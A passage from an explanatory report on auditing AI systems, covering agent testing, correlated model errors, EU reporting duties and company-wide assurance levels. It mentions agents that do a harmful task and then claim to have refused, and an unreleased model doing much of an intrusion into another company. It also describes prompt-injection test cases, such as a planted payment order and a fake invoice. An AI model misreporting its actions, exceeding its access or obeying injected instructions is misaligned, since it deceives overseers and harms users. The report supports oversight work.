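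The three results average 45 per cent, which hides how well the model behaved under a plain request and how badly it behaved under slight pressure. Eticas instead grades a system on its worst result, so this model gets an E, the lowest grade, with a note that the problem appeared in more than one test.

Eticas gives its worst severity score to a leak rate of 60 per cent when the address came from the conversation, but 30 per cent is enough when it came from the training data, because the user does not know the information is there. The distinction is reasonable, but the exact figures are a matter of judgement, and Eticas calls them a first attempt. It keeps its thresholds for most other risks private, so outsiders cannot check whether an A from Eticas means much. The firm also warns that a live product behaves differently from a model under a benchmark, so the E applies only to the model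 and not to anything built on it.

### Products that act

An AI agent takes actions through tools, such as reading files, sending emails or moving money. Only three of the 17 products in Singapore's pilot used a language model to direct such actions. When the sandbox opened, it added agents, data leaks and prompt injection to its scope, according to Techgoondu's *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents prompt injections* (2025). In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. Testers in the sandbox have since examined a hiring agent from impress.ai and an accounting product that uses agents.

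Government bodies in nine jurisdictions, including Singapore, the United Kingdom, Kenya and Japan, produced the most detailed public account of how to test agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes giving two models 158 tasks in English and eight other languages. Half the tasks were about fraud and half were about leaks of sensitive information. The tools were simulated, so an agent that tried to steal money could not take any.

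| Kind of task | Example | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Retrieve someone else's chat history | Refusing |
| Ordinary request with an injected instruction | Read a file that contains an order to send the user's money to a stranger | Ignoring or refusing the order without refusing the user's request |
| Ordinary request with a hidden danger | Post the tweets in a file, one of which contains a password | Doing the task safely or asking the user first |

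An agent that refused everything would therefore fail many of the tests, which is sensible because nobody would use it. But in tasks with a hidden danger, an agent could also fail because it could not use the tools. A low pass rate might then mean that the agent is dangerous or only that it is incompetent, and a company would fix those problems differently. The AI Security Institute, which led the exercise's separate work on cybersecurity, lists the need to look beyond pass and fail among its lessons.

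The evaluators judged everything the agent did, including its reasoning and each use of a tool. They needed the full record because an agent can carry out a harmful task and then tell the user that it refused, and an auditor who read only the last message would pass the agent. The record can also expose unsafe reasoning in a case that happened to end well. This is another reason auditors of agents need more access than auditors of simple chatbots.

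Seah and colleagues wanted to improve testing methods, and they gave the models only a simple set-up with few safeguards, so their exercise is closer to a model audit than to an audit of a commercial product.

A trial by Google and three Singapore agencies came closer to real use. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026) describes about four months of work with agents that operate a computer. The agents checked government websites and found faults that staff had planted, such as inactive pages and filler text. They also ran safety tests on chatbots, with some errors, and guided people through applications for social assistance. The Cyber Security Agency names prompt injection as the most prominent security risk. It recommends that a person approve high-risk actions in advance and review other actions afterwards if they can be undone. The trial was not an independent audit,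 because Google has a commercial interest in agents and helped run it.

### One flaw, many auditors

Application auditors look at one product at a time, so they can miss a fault that many products share. Suppose 40 companies build chatbots on the same model, and the model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 500. Each company hires its own auditor, who runs 300 tests. On average, 22 of the auditors will see no failures, 13 will see one, and five will see two or more. Most auditors will report either nothing or a single odd reply, which the company may fix with a line in its system prompt. Anyone who combined all 12,000 tests would find about 24 similar failures and suspect the model.

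The auditors could miss the pattern even if the companies used different models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied how often models make the same mistakes. They used 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public leaderboard, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions on another, run by the company Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

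| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer, on average | Expected if models picked wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same basic architecture. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

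Some of this agreement may come from the questions. If one wrong answer is especially plausible, good models may all choose it, as good students do, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. The cause matters less to an auditor than the result, which is that a company gets less protection than it might expect from switching to a rival's model or checking one model's answers with another.

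The study also simulated a job market, using real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 per cent (0.75 to the power of 20) would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. If every firm used the same model for the same job, 75 per cent would get none, because the firms would all interview the same people.

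An auditor at any of these firms would see a tool that selects a quarter of applicants for interviews, as intended. The selection rates for men and women might be equal too. Someone would have to compare the firms' lists to notice that every firm was rejecting the same people. New York City's Local Law 144 requires companies to audit their hiring tools, but Kim and colleagues found little research on several firms sharing one algorithm.

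Being rejected everywhere is not always unfair, since some applicants may suit none of the jobs. Similarity between models also had some benefits in the simulation. When each firm could hire only one person, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better if all the firms used the same model, because the applicants it favoured received several offers and could choose between them. Firms did best at hiring strong candidates when they used the latest models, which were more accurate but also more alike than a random selection of models. An auditor who finds correlated decisions therefore still has to work out who gains and who loses.

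Correlated errors can also affect the auditors' own tools. Most testers in Singapore's pilot used a language model to mark a product's answers, because people are too slow and expensive to mark thousands of them. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was often strongest for models from the judge's own company. PwC wrote in the pilot's report that it knew of this risk but had not yet seen the problem in its own work. To detect it, a tester has to compare the judge's marks with those of human experts, which most of the pilot's testers did to some extent.

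### Selective audits and continuous monitoring

Application audits are selective, but they are the scheme's only continuous monitoring, so a product that isn't selected for an audit gets no independent monitoring. This is hard to reconcile with the proposal's claim that some auditing must continue after release.

Risk is the obvious basis for choosing which applications to audit, but somebody has to estimate it before seeing the effects. A regulator would probably choose a diagnostic tool for hospitals and leave out a general chatbot, even though many people ask general chatbots about their symptoms. The three models in Bean's medical study were also general-purpose models. An AI teddy bear might also have seemed harmless before somebody asked it about matches.

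Selective monitoring is better at catching faults that many products share than faults peculiar to one product. Suppose auditors monitor a random 5 per cent of products and always notice a fault in a product they monitor. If only one product has the fault, they have a 5 per cent chance of catching it. If the fault comes from a model that 100 products share, they have a 99.4 per cent chance of catching it in at least one (1 − 0.95^100), though they may not realise that the other 99 have it too. A small random sample could therefore give warning of widespread faults, provided that auditors report what they find to the model's developer.

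Another option is to separate monitoring from auditing. Every downstream developer could monitor its own product, mostly with software, and auditors could check whether the monitoring works well at a selection of firms. The proposal comes close to this, since its application auditors would check a firm's monitoring plan. But a firm has little reason to look hard for faults it would then have to fix or report, especially if it doesn't expect an audit.

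The 2024 chapter suggests that model developers make access to their models conditional on an application audit, and concedes that they might lose some customers. OpenAI cut off FoloToy after PIRG's report, but under a conditional access rule it could have asked for evidence before the bear went on sale. If the rule covered every customer, application audits would no longer be selective, and the cost might drive small firms to developers that don't require an audit. If it covered only risky uses, the developer would have to know what each customer was building and keep checking, because a firm that signs up to make a recipe app can later put the same model in a toy.

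## How findings should pass between the three audits

A developer that knew what each customer was building would also know whom to warn about a fault in its model. Such warnings are a large part of what Mökander and colleagues mean by coordinating the audits. Different auditors may well carry out the three audits, because few organisations understand corporate governance, model testing and a field such as medicine equally well. Findings therefore have to pass between organisations that may have no contract with one another.

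### What each audit sends and receives

The 2023 proposal describes five links:

| What passes | From | To | What the receiver does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended and prohibited uses | Governance audit | Application auditor | Checks that the developer allows the product's purpose |
| Known limitations | Model audit | Application auditor | Checks that the product's designers took them into account |
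| Known limitations | Model audit | Developer | Retrains the model and sets licence terms |
| Output logs from products in use | Application audit | Developer | Redesigns the model and revises its model card |
| Evidence about monitoring plans and the handling of feedback | Developer | Governance auditor | Checks that the plans exist and that feedback leads to changes |

The last row describes a check on the other links. Mökander and colleagues argue that monitoring a product depends on the model's developer having a monitoring plan, and that only a governance auditor can verify that the developer has one.

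In the diagram in their 2024 chapter, Mökander and colleagues also name training datasets, environmental data, impact reports and an analysis of failure modes among the links between the audits, but they say little about how to use them.

The logs go to the developer, but nobody has to send them to the model auditor, who might then run the same tests next year and miss the same fault. Application auditors also have no direct way to warn each other. If one of them finds a fault in a model, the others will learn of it only if the developer revises the model card.

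### One fault in a clinic's advice service

Suppose a clinic builds an online service that asks patients about their symptoms and tells them to stay at home, see a doctor or go to hospital. The service consists of a general-purpose model from a large developer, a system prompt and some of the clinic's own software. The example and its numbers are invented.

Before the model's release, a model auditor tests it on 500 descriptions of urgent illnesses. The model recommends hospital 95 per cent of the time when the most important symptom is in the first message, but only 70 per cent of the time when the same symptom comes up several messages later, because it tends to stick to its first conclusion. The developer cannot fix this weakness before the launch, so it describes it in the model card. Meanwhile, a governance auditor has made sure that the developer keeps a clear list of permitted uses,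 which allows health advice for adults but not for children.

The clinic's application auditor reads both documents. The clinic had planned to advise parents about their babies, which the developer prohibits, so it drops that part of the service. The auditor then asks what the clinic has done about symptoms that patients mention late. The clinic has added a questionnaire about 20 danger signs, which every patient fills in before the chat begins. The auditor runs 300 test conversations, each in one sitting, and the service recognises every urgent case.

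Once the service opens, some patients close the chat in the evening and return in the morning with a new symptom. The questionnaire does not run again, and the model repeats the previous day's advice. Both auditors knew about the weakness, but neither thought to test a conversation that resumed after an overnight break.

In its first three months the service has 20,000 conversations, and in 800 of them the patient comes back after several hours. The clinic's software flags every patient who went to hospital soon after the service had advised against it, and nurses read those conversations. They find 24 in which a new symptom should have changed the advice. That is 3 per cent of the interrupted conversations but 0.12 per cent of the total. An auditor who read 300 of the 20,000 conversations at random would have had about a 30 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the 24.

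The clinic changes its software that day to rerun the questionnaire whenever a patient returns. It also sends the developer a report with the exact version of the model, the system prompt and several made-up conversations that reproduce the fault. The developer finds that the fault also appears without the clinic's prompt, so the cause must lie in the model. It adds conversations with late symptoms to the model's post-training, which raises the model's score on them from 70 to 90 per cent. It also mentions interrupted conversations in the model card.

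Before the clinic switches to the new version, its auditor repeats the old tests and adds some overnight ones. On the next visit to the developer, the governance auditor picks the clinic's report out of the files and traces how the developer handled it, from its arrival to the revision of the model card.

The clinic protected its own patients without help from the developer, but it could not have protected the patients of other companies that use the same model.

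### Taking away one link at a time

If the application auditor never receives the list of permitted uses, the clinic goes on to advise parents about babies using the model, and the auditor may find nothing unlawful in that. The developer ruled out advice about children because it had not tested the model for it, so a model audit would not reveal the problem either. The mistake continues until someone finds it in the clinic's logs, by which time some babies may have been harmed.

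If nobody passes on the limitations, the clinic has no particular reason to add a questionnaire. Suppose 1,000 of the 20,000 conversations concern urgent illnesses, and in 200 of those the patient mentions the most important symptom late. At the rates the model auditor measured, the service would miss 60 of the 200 cases (30 per cent) instead of 10 (5 per cent). The application auditor might find the weakness independently, but testers who write tidy descriptions of illnesses tend to put every symptom in the first message.

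If the clinic doesn't share its logs, its own service still improves, but the model and its card don't change. A pharmacy or an insurer that builds a similar service will then have to discover the same fault through its own patients.

The loss of the governance auditor's check is the hardest to notice. The clinic sends its report and gets an automatic reply, but nobody at the developer reads the report. Other companies' patients are no better off than if the clinic had sent nothing, but the clinic now believes the developer is dealing with the problem.

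### What EU law requires developers to pass on

The European Union's AI Act creates a legal counterpart to the first two links. A company that provides a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and make it available to the authorities and to firms that plan to build the model into their own systems, according to the European Commission's summary, *Article 53*. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), in its latest update, explains that these rules have applied since 2 August 2025 and that enforcement began a year later. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that delayed the rules for high-risk systems but left the duties for general-purpose models in place, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027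 to comply.

The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of the documentation. They include the model's intended tasks, the acceptable use policies, the release date and the versions of relevant software. The clinic's auditor could therefore expect to receive the list of permitted uses.

The law is vaguer about limitations. Developers must give downstream firms a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, but the annex does not list test results among the minimum contents. INNOQ's *Article 53* explains that evaluation results belong in a separate file, which developers keep for regulators. A developer could cover every item in the annex without telling the clinic about late symptoms, but it would still have to argue that the clinic had a good understanding of the model.

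The Act also lets the developer describe its own model, whereas under the three-audit scheme an independent auditor would report the weakness.

### Incident reports go to regulators

The Act has two separate duties to report serious incidents. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The compliance guide *EU AI Act* notes that these are generally models whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. Companies that provide high-risk products must report to national authorities.

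In December 2026 the second duty has little practical effect, because the rules for high-risk systems have not started. According to the European Parliament's briefing, they begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The clinic's service could fall into either group, depending on its purpose. Until then the clinic probably has no duty to report under the AI Act, although the EU's rules on medical devices have their own reporting system.

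Even when both duties apply, they will not replace the output logs. A serious incident is one that leads to a death, serious damage to someone's health or a comparably grave result. If two of the clinic's 24 patients became seriously ill because they reached hospital late, and the other 22 recovered, the clinic would report only two cases, although the developer could learn from all 24.

The clinic would also send its report to a national authority, and the Act does not oblige it to tell the developer, who could redesign the model. An official who received similar reports from a clinic in Spain and a pharmacy in Poland might recognise a common cause, but only if both reports named the model and somebody compared them. This is not a defect in the Act, because regulators need incident reports to enforce the law. But developers and their customers still have to arrange, by contract or out of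 goodwill, for ordinary faults to be reported back to the developer.

### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which 13 independent experts wrote in 2025, explains how developers can meet their duties under the Act. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories promise to respond, normally within 14 days, when a downstream firm asks for information it needs to understand a model's capabilities and limitations. The clinic could therefore ask how the model behaves when a symptom comes up late. However, a clinic that has never heard of the weakness is unlikely to ask about it.

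For models with systemic risk, signatories also promise to make it easier for downstream firms and users to report serious incidents to the signatories or the authorities. This is the closest the EU's rules come to a path for findings from the clinic back to the developer, but it covers only serious incidents.

The Code is weaker on publication. It only encourages developers to "consider whether the documented information can be disclosed" to the public, so a company could consider disclosure, decide against it and still keep its promise.

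Not every developer has signed the Code. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 developers on what they make public, lists seven that had signed all of it: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, which leaves out the promise to answer downstream firms. AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Midjourney had not signed at all. These companies must still obey the Act if they offer their models in the EU, but a clinic that uses one of their models cannot rely on getting an answer within 14 days.

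Signing does not prove that a company complies with the Act either. Only official European standards would create a legal presumption of compliance, and by October 2026 the Commission had not yet asked anyone to write them for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's briefing.

### A shared system for reporting flaws

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a broader way to send findings back, based on software security, where outsiders who find a weakness can report it to the company through an established procedure. Testers would describe flaws on a standard form. Developers would accept reports about many kinds of flaw and promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith. A shared centre would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect.

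The three audits lack a way to get the clinic's report to other developers and other users of the same model without waiting for a new model card. The centre would provide one. The report might also help users of rival models, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Reporters would not have to be auditors, so a nurse who noticed the strange morning advice could fill in the form.

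A central system has drawbacks. Somebody has to sort serious reports from duplicates and misunderstandings, and a description of how to get around a safeguard could help an attacker if it circulated before the developer had a fix. A fault like the clinic's is safer to share, because few people would want to exploit it. The centre could deliver a report but not make anyone act on it, so a governance auditor would still have to check what the developer did next.

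Many developers are far from ready for such a system. Wan and colleagues asked, among other things, whether companies protect good-faith researchers from legal action, disclose serious incidents, summarise the feedback they receive and have a procedure for outsiders to report flaws. The average score in this area was 43 per cent, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI scored zero.

### What developers disclose about use

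The index gives an idea of which links have the most public material. It has 100 indicators, each worth one point, and covers the whole supply chain from training data to effects on society.

| Topic | Link it bears on | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Permitted and prohibited uses | 69% |
| Safeguards and guidance for downstream developers | Known limitations | 75% |
| Risks of the model | Known limitations | 32% |
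| Usage data | Return of information from products | 25% |
| Impact, including which products and customers use the model | Return of information from products | 29% |

All 13 companies publish lists of the uses they permit and prohibit, and they don't need a governance audit to do so. This weakens the 2024 chapter's claim that functionality auditors can check a product against the model's intended uses only because governance audits oblige developers to define them. A governance audit adds a check that the list is complete and that the company enforces it.

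Companies publish much less about a model's weaknesses than about its strengths. Twelve of the 13 had published tests of their model's capabilities, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) had tested their model's risks before release and published the results at release. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI had shown how well their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because good results help sell a model, while a published risk may help someone sue.

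The scores are lowest for what happens after release. No company gave detailed figures for how much people use its main model. Six of the 13 scored zero on usage data, and without IBM and Writer the average would fall from 25 to about 13 per cent. A high score does not always mean that a company knows much, because a company also gets a point if it admits that it lacks a piece of information and names whoever has it. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, both said that they lacked important information from the firms that deploy their models. Writer got full marks for usage data, although much of what its customers do is hidden from it.

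Anthropic did better than most because it had published an analysis of a million consumer conversations and a study of the economic tasks people use its models for. This research is useful for seeing what people ask a chatbot, but Anthropic could not use it to discover that a clinic's questionnaire fails to run in the morning, because that fault shows up only when somebody compares the advice with what happened to the patient.

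The index measures what companies tell the public, so low scores are weak evidence about private exchanges, such as detailed logs a developer might exchange with a large customer. They are better evidence about what a small clinic can find out, because it has little power to demand more. The scores also describe each company's main model as of May 2025, so some will be out of date.

The average total fell from 58 points in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but this trend is harder to interpret because Wan and colleagues had made the marking stricter and 55 of the 100 indicators were new. The fall in cooperation is clearer. In 2025, 30 per cent of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

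### Patients' secrets and companies' secrets

The most useful evidence is often the hardest to share. The clinic's 24 conversations contain health records, which European law specially protects. Deleting the names may not be enough, because a rare illness, an age and a date can identify someone in a small town. In the imaginary case, the clinic instead wrote new conversations that reproduced the fault. This works when the clinic understands what triggers the fault. If it knows only that something went wrong in 24 very different conversations, it may not be able to write a new one that reproduces the fault.

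The clinic also has commercial reasons to withhold information. Its system prompt is part of what it sells, and a written report of bad advice could become evidence in a lawsuit. The developer has similar worries about its model, and the Act allows it to protect trade secrets when it shares details with downstream firms.

Companies sometimes have less reason for secrecy than they suggest. In the index, Anthropic and Google cited security as a reason for withholding some information. Yet both, like six other companies, disclosed enough about how they prevent the theft of their models to earn the point for it. Wan and colleagues think that this level of openness weakens security little or not at all. Mentioning late symptoms in a model card would weaken it even less.

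### When the model changes under the product

A report about a model helps only if the sender and the receiver mean the same version. Suppose the developer had replaced the clinic's model halfway through the three months, under the same name:

| Version | Interrupted conversations | Bad advice | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 400 | 22 | 5.5% |
| New | 400 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Both, in a log without version numbers | 800 | 24 | 3% |

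The clinic would report a failure rate of 3 per cent, which is wrong for both versions. The developer would test the new version, find almost no failures and close the case. It would not learn that the old version, which other customers might still be using, failed nearly twice as often as the clinic had reported.

All 13 companies in the index publish a log of changes to their models. But Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI did not disclose their rules for numbering and retiring versions. Without those rules, a downstream firm may struggle to confirm that it is using the version it tested. Some developers let customers stay on a fixed version for a time. The clinic should use that option if available, record the version with every conversation, and ask its auditor to repeat the tests before it switches versions.

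### Reports that nobody has to answer

Developers in the EU have to make documentation available, but a downstream firm can build a product without reading it. Under the three-audit scheme, an application auditor would catch this, but application audits are selective, so many firms would not have one.

In the other direction, a developer can usually ignore a report from a customer. A downstream firm may complain to the AI Office if it believes the developer has broken the Act, but failing to answer an email about late symptoms is unlikely to count as a breach. A developer may even prefer not to investigate, because once it confirms a fault it can no longer say it did not know.

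Mökander and colleagues ask governance auditors to check that developers have ways to receive feedback from application audits. A strict auditor could go beyond confirming that a mailbox exists by taking 50 reports from the past year and counting how many received a reply from a person, how many the developer tried to reproduce, and how many led to a change in the model or its card. The auditor could also submit a few reports of real faults unannounced and track what happened to them. Publishing the counts would let customers compare developers while revealing little about any particular weakness.

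### Models that anyone can download

The return path is weakest for open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers. Five of the 13 companies in the index had released their main model this way: AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta. If the clinic downloads one of these models, the developer receives no logs and may not know that the clinic exists. The developer also cannot repair the clinic's copy, so the clinic has to notice that a better version is available and install it.

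Less information may reach the clinic if the model is open-source. INNOQ notes that the AI Act exempts open-source models from the documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk. The developer can still publish a good model card, and anyone can test the model without asking permission.

Modified copies make it harder to decide who should receive a finding. In their 2024 chapter, Mökander and colleagues point out that people continually retrain open models and upload the results to sites such as Hugging Face, so it is hard to know which version to audit and when. If the clinic used a copy that a stranger had retrained on medical textbooks, a fault might come from the original model or from the retraining. The clinic could report it to the original developer or to the stranger, who may have stopped maintaining the copy long ago.

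Downloading a model removes two of the other obstacles. The clinic's copy stays the same until the clinic changes it, and patients' words don't have to leave the building. A clinic with good engineers and a good auditor may benefit more from this than from a developer who can see the logs but does not read them.

The download page could provide part of the missing path for findings, since most users visit it at least once. The site could keep a public list of known faults for each version and accept reports from anyone, including people who run modified copies. A clinic that downloaded the model last year and never came back would not see new entries unless the site also offered to email users about serious ones.

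## Risks that fall between the layers

Something that none of the three auditors examined could still harm people, even if a developer, its model and a product built on the model all pass their audits and every finding reaches the right people. Such gaps can result from what Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error", in which an auditor examines one part of a company or system, perhaps very well, and then treats the result as a verdict on the whole.

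Brundage and colleagues think this is especially likely at the leading AI companies. Risks there depend on how models, software and internal procedures interact, and much of the relevant information is secret or soon out of date. Auditors can also easily end up examining what is easiest to understand instead of what is most dangerous. Brundage and colleagues describe four kinds of abstraction error. They mainly criticize audits of single components, and they list the three-layer scheme among the work they built on, so it is worth checking whether three coordinated auditors would make the same mistakes.

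### Versions and settings that nobody tested

A developer rarely has just one model. Besides the version in its public chatbot, it may have research models, previews for partners, copies fine-tuned for particular customers, and internal tools with more permissions than any public product. "Portfolio blindness" means judging all of these by the most visible or best-behaved one.

Suppose auditors test a public chatbot and find that it refuses to write software for breaking into computers. The developer also supplies a version without that safeguard to a security firm, whose staff need such software to test their clients' defences. A criminal guesses an employee's password and uses the unrestricted version. The model auditor's report is still accurate, but it covers only the public version. A governance auditor who asked for a list of every version would probably have noticed the unrestricted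 one, as long as the list was complete.

An auditor who tests the right model can still miss problems caused by "configuration drift", a change in the settings around the model. Developers and their customers can change the system prompt, the filters, the tools, the memory and the sources a model searches without changing its weights. Grok's outbursts in 2025 followed changes of this kind. More mundanely, a homework helper might pass its audit while it can answer only from a set of textbooks. If the company turns on web search a month later, the helper could start repeating dieting advice from a forum to 12-year-olds.

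Sometimes an auditor tests settings that were never typical. For example, a company may send requests to a smaller model at busy times, so an auditor who ran the tests at night might not have tested the model that most people use at noon.

The three-layer scheme guards against drift by continuously monitoring applications, but only those that somebody selects for an audit. Brundage and colleagues want every audit conclusion to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse when these change materially. They admit that there is no agreement on how large a change must be to count as material.

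### Safe parts that combine unsafely

Suppose an accounts department connects two AI agents from different companies. The reading agent reads incoming invoices and adds new suppliers to a list. The paying agent pays invoices, but only from suppliers on the list. Each agent passes its own application audit, because the reading agent cannot move money and the paying agent cannot pay anyone who isn't listed. A fraudster then emails a fake invoice. The reading agent adds the fraudster to the list, and the paying agent pays the invoice.

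Brundage and colleagues call this kind of safety "non-compositional", meaning that safe parts do not guarantee a safe whole. This can also help a company, since strong controls around a model with worrying abilities may keep the risk low.

Rare failures also add up when an agent takes many steps. Suppose a model auditor finds that a model makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 steps, and that an agent built on it takes 200 steps to finish a typical task. The chance of at least one mistake in a task is

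1 − (1 − 0.0001)^200 ≈ 0.0198

or about 2 per cent. The agent's maker adds a filter that caught 90 per cent of dangerous steps in a separate test. If it also catches 90 per cent of this model's mistakes, only one step in 100,000 goes wrong unnoticed, and the share of spoiled tasks falls to about 0.2 per cent.

But the filter may miss the very mistakes that the model makes. This could easily happen if the developer used a similar filter during post-training, because the model's remaining mistakes would mostly be ones that such a filter does not recognise.

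| Share of the model's mistakes that the filter catches | Mistakes that get through, per 100,000 steps | Spoiled tasks, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10 | 198 |
| 90% | 1 | 20 |
| 20% | 8 | 159 |

These figures assume that every step is equally risky, that a mistake by the model or a miss by the filter at one step does not affect the odds at another, and that one uncaught mistake spoils a task. Real tasks may differ. If mistakes came in bunches of ten within a single task, the same average rate would spoil only 0.2 per cent of tasks even without a filter. If instead the model's error rate rose to one in 1,000 for the last 100 steps, about 10 per cent of unfiltered tasks would go wrong.

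An application auditor can avoid most of this guesswork by testing the finished agent. If the filter caught only 20 per cent of the mistakes, an auditor who ran 300 complete tasks would have a 99 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. The three-layer scheme can therefore deal with this problem, provided that somebody tests the assembled product rather than just multiplying the numbers in two reports. It deals less well with the fake invoice, because the customer joined the two agents together and each auditor examined only one of them.

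### A secure product and exposed weights

A developer might protect its public service with logins, usage limits and staff who watch for abuse, yet keep a copy of the model's weights on a research server that hundreds of employees and contractors can reach. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without these protections. An auditor who looked only at the service would badly underestimate the danger, an error that Brundage and colleagues call "boundary mismatch". They report that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies, and suspect there have been many other cases.

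The 2023 proposal by Mökander and colleagues does little to address theft of a model's weights. Its "information security" tests for model auditors concern leaks of training data. Governance auditors have access to the company's facilities and could inspect the server that holds the weights, but none of their three main tasks specifically requires it.

### Models that stay inside the company

The largest gap concerns models that a developer uses internally but does not release. Mökander and colleagues schedule the model audit before release, so a model with no release date might never be audited. They also place continuous monitoring in downstream applications, which an internal model does not have. Yet such a model may be writing the company's code, running its experiments and helping to train the next model.

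This gap matters more than it did in 2023. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. One option under discussion is to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

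The sources are anonymous and many worry about their employers' priorities, so outsiders should be cautious about accepting the sources' judgement that the models are unsafe. The gap in ability is easier to confirm. For example, an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the help of an unreleased version of Claude.

If a company decided that a model was too dangerous to release, the three-layer scheme would reduce scrutiny of it just when its developers trusted it least. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI says that during its internal tests in July 2026, an unreleased research model did much of the work in an intrusion into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

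Governance auditors could check the safeguards around some of these models, but they would not test what the models can do.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the think tank IAPS, proposes that developers write a risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. In the report, the developer would argue that the model is safe to use, usually covering only its most capable or riskiest internal model. Developers would give regulators the details about insider threats in confidence. They would still be judging themselves, but auditors would have a specific argument to check.

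### The company as the unit of audit

Brundage and colleagues would make the developer as a whole the main thing that auditors judge. An audit could still concentrate on one model, but the auditors would have to explain how that model fits into the rest of the company's work. To get a full picture, they would use three "lenses":

- **Models and systems:** released and unreleased models, along with their prompts, filters and security software.
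- **Computing hardware:** how many chips the company has, how well it protects them and what it uses them for.
- **Governance:** who makes decisions about safety, how the company responds to incidents and whether staff cut corners.

The hardware lens has no real counterpart in the three-layer scheme. It lets auditors discover a model that nobody has mentioned. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, which makes 9 million chip-days. Its records show 4 million for training, 3 million for running products and 1 million for experiments. The remaining 1 million is equivalent to about 11,000 chips for the whole period. Those chips might have been idle or under repair, or the developer might have used them to train a model that it left off its list of models.

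This sort of accounting is technically difficult. At the less demanding levels of audit, Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to accept much of what a company says about its chips.

Their proposal does not claim to cover every risk either. It deals with deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and harms from interacting with AI, such as emotional dependence. They compared these categories with the 300 most recent cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The only cases that did not fit had done little harm or did not involve frontier AI, such as self-driving car incidents. This is reasonable evidence that the categories cover familiar harms, but past incidents are a poor guide to catastrophes that have not happened yet.

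Brundage and colleagues deliberately leave out what they call structural risks, such as a gradual loss of human skills or the transformation of the economy. A company-wide audit would help copywriters who lose their work to AI no more than the three separate audits would.

### Four levels of assurance

"We audited the company" could mean that two people spent three weeks testing one model, or that a large team worked in the company's offices for years. To make the difference clear, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level is a degree of confidence that an audit's conclusion deserves, given the auditors' time, access and methods.

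| Level | Time and access | What auditors could detect | What they still have to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | That most of the company's statements are true |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to the internals of important systems, plus logs, decision records and staff from several departments | Careless practices; results that the company picked because they looked good | That the parts they sampled are typical and nobody is deceiving them |
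| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, records and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large training runs that the company did not disclose | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, checks on the chips themselves, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat |

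Below AAL-3, auditors can find honest mistakes but are unlikely to catch a company that tries to fool them. AAL-4 borrows from arms control inspections, and Brundage and colleagues think the United States and China might one day need it to check each other's compliance with shared safety standards. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

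At AAL-1, auditors examine one system and the decisions connected with it, which falls well short of a company-wide audit. They could therefore make most of the abstraction errors that the proposal is supposed to prevent. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an audit at this level reveals relatively little about the company as a whole. A developer that passed the three audits of the 2023 proposal, with the broad access that Mökander and colleagues want for governance auditors, might well have had more thorough scrutiny than one that passed at AAL-1.

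### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

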